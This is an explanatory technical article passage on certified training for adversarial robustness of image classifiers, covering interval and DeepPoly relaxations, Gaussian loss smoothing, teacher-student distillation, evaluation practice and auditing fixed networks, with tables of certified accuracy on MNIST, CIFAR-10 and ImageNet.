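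Jovanović and colleagues tested the effect of jumps most directly, by deliberately loosening intervals in two ways. One version widened every interval by a constant ω at each end. The other widened each end by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped as the interval moved, which made it tighter but discontinuous. For ω = 1.5 on MNIST, the continuous version certified 77.3%. The discontinuous version certified 79.6% at the lowest jump frequency, 71.9% at 300 times that frequency and 11.3% at 1,000 times. Tightness helped when jumps were rare, but frequent jumps made training fail.

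The evidence for the other cause is less direct. DeepZ's loss has no jumps, yet DeepZ did worse than intervals, which fits the explanation but doesn't exclude others. Jovanović and colleagues modified the relaxations to remove one problem at a time, but the changes often made another property worse, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed intervals.

### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss causes the paradox, smoothing the loss should help training with tighter relaxations. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at each setting of the weights with its average over small random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that the averaged loss has no jumps and that its local optima are less sharp. In one test, a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶ for the changes left a poor local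 minimum in place, 5 × 10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5 × 10⁻⁴ made the loss almost flat.

The exact average is too hard to compute, so the paper uses two approximations. PGPE changes the weights in opposite directions, compares the losses, and estimates a gradient from many such pairs. It needs no derivatives of the bound but requires a lot of computation. RGS averages the gradients at a few randomly changed weight settings (two in the experiments) and is up to 40 times faster. Unlike PGPE, it is not guaranteed to follow the smoothed loss where the original loss is discontinuous.

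The next table gives certified shares for a small convolutional network trained with different relaxations. A strong verifier that splits cases computed the shares for all of them.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary gradients | DeepPoly, ordinary gradients | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23 | 90.04 | 87.02 | 91.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23 | 66.69 | 74.00 | 74.28 |
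| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69 | 36.72 | 34.09 | 38.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72 | 22.97 | 21.75 | 22.19 |

With PGPE, DeepPoly did better than intervals in every case, as the explanation predicts. But DeepPoly with PGPE beat intervals with ordinary gradients only at the smaller radii. The PGPE runs also started from networks already trained against attacks, so smoothing alone doesn't explain how their results differ from those of ordinary training.

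RGS used the same settings as ordinary training, which makes the comparison easier to interpret. Balauca and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters at ε = 2/255. DeepPoly with RGS reached 72.64% accuracy and 59.34% certified accuracy. MTL-IBP, which trains on a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval-based loss, reached 70.60% and 56.36%. On a network with 17.2 million parameters, MTL-IBP reached 78.82% and 63.24%. Training that network with DeepPoly would have taken too much computation, so MTL-IBP gave the better final result despite its looser bounds.

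### The accuracy cost in 2026

All recent leading methods are still based on interval propagation, according to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). These methods usually combine it with attacks. SABR, for example, propagates a small box around an attack point instead of the whole perturbation set. The training loss is then no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but a separate verifier checks the finished network, so the certificates are still valid.

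*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) improves such a method through distillation. A "teacher" network is trained only against attacks. A "student" with the same architecture, whose training also uses interval bounds, learns to produce values similar to the teacher's in its last hidden layer. In the next table, the certified shares come from the first 500 test images, so they can slightly exceed the shares that withstood attack.

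| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy (%) | Withstood attack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Student | 81.55 | 70.71 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher | 78.16 | 41.62 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Student | 55.13 | 36.80 | 35.8 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher | 47.18 | 34.17 | 17.4 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Student | 43.78 | 32.30 | 32.6 |
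| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Teacher | 40.30 | 25.34 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | Student | 28.17 | 17.87 | 5.6 |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained to be certifiable was less accurate than one trained only against attacks, by about 7 percentage points at ε = 2/255 and 23 at 8/255. Distillation narrowed the gap slightly. Over repeated runs at 2/255, it raised average accuracy from 79.8% to 81.6% and the certified share from 63.5% to 64.4%. At 8/255, it raised accuracy by about one point and hardly changed the certified share.

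Published comparisons between methods can be misleading because each method has settings that trade accuracy against certified robustness. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore ran 300 trials per method on each benchmark and compared the best trade-offs. Older methods improved substantially with better settings. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, plain interval training was among the best methods when accuracy had priority. Certified robustness at this radius had barely improved since the first interval-based methods, though progress was clearer at small radii.

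Kaulen and colleagues also found that researchers commonly choose settings using the test images. When the team chose settings on separate validation images instead, every method had worse test results on CIFAR-10. Published figures in this field are therefore likely to be somewhat too high.

### Lower sensitivity or a smaller gap

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true robust share lies between 1.2% and 73.26% for the teacher, and between 64.4% and 70.71% for the student. The attack succeeded slightly more often against the student, so the student's much higher certified share probably comes mainly from being easier to verify. The attack may have missed many of the teacher's errors, but the teacher would fall to the student's level only if the attack had missed errors on several percent of all test images.

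Interval training can leave almost no images undecided. In the tests by Balauca and colleagues, the small CIFAR-10 network trained with intervals at 2/255 withstood attack on 37.70% of images, and the verifier certified 37.69%. But the network classified only 48% of unperturbed images correctly. Training with DeepPoly and PGPE raised that accuracy to 54% but left 1.25% of images undecided.

These comparisons measure robust accuracy, which depends on both the network's sensitivity and its margins. A network can become less sensitive without withstanding more attacks if its margins also shrink. Determining how much training lowered the sensitivity and how much it tightened the bound requires exact sensitivity values, which are available only for small networks. For larger ones, a researcher can compare a Lipschitz bound with the norm of the Jacobian at sampled inputs. If training reduces the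 bound much more than this norm, the gap between the bound and the true sensitivity may have narrowed, but the samples could also have missed the inputs where the norm is largest.

### Networks that cannot be retrained

Certified training doesn't help an auditor assessing a network already in use. Retraining produces a different network, and a certificate for the new one proves nothing about the original. Distillation has the same limitation. De Palma's student network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 6.7 percentage points less accurate than its teacher, so the two must give different labels on at least 6.7% of the test images.

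An auditor could use a rewritten network only with proof that it computes the same function on the relevant inputs. Replacing ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) with ReLU(x + 1) − 1 meets this condition on [−1, 1], but training for tight bounds, as Jovanović and colleagues and other researchers do, changes the function as well as its bounds. For a fixed network, the auditor has to reduce the gap with better relaxations, additional constraints or splitting.
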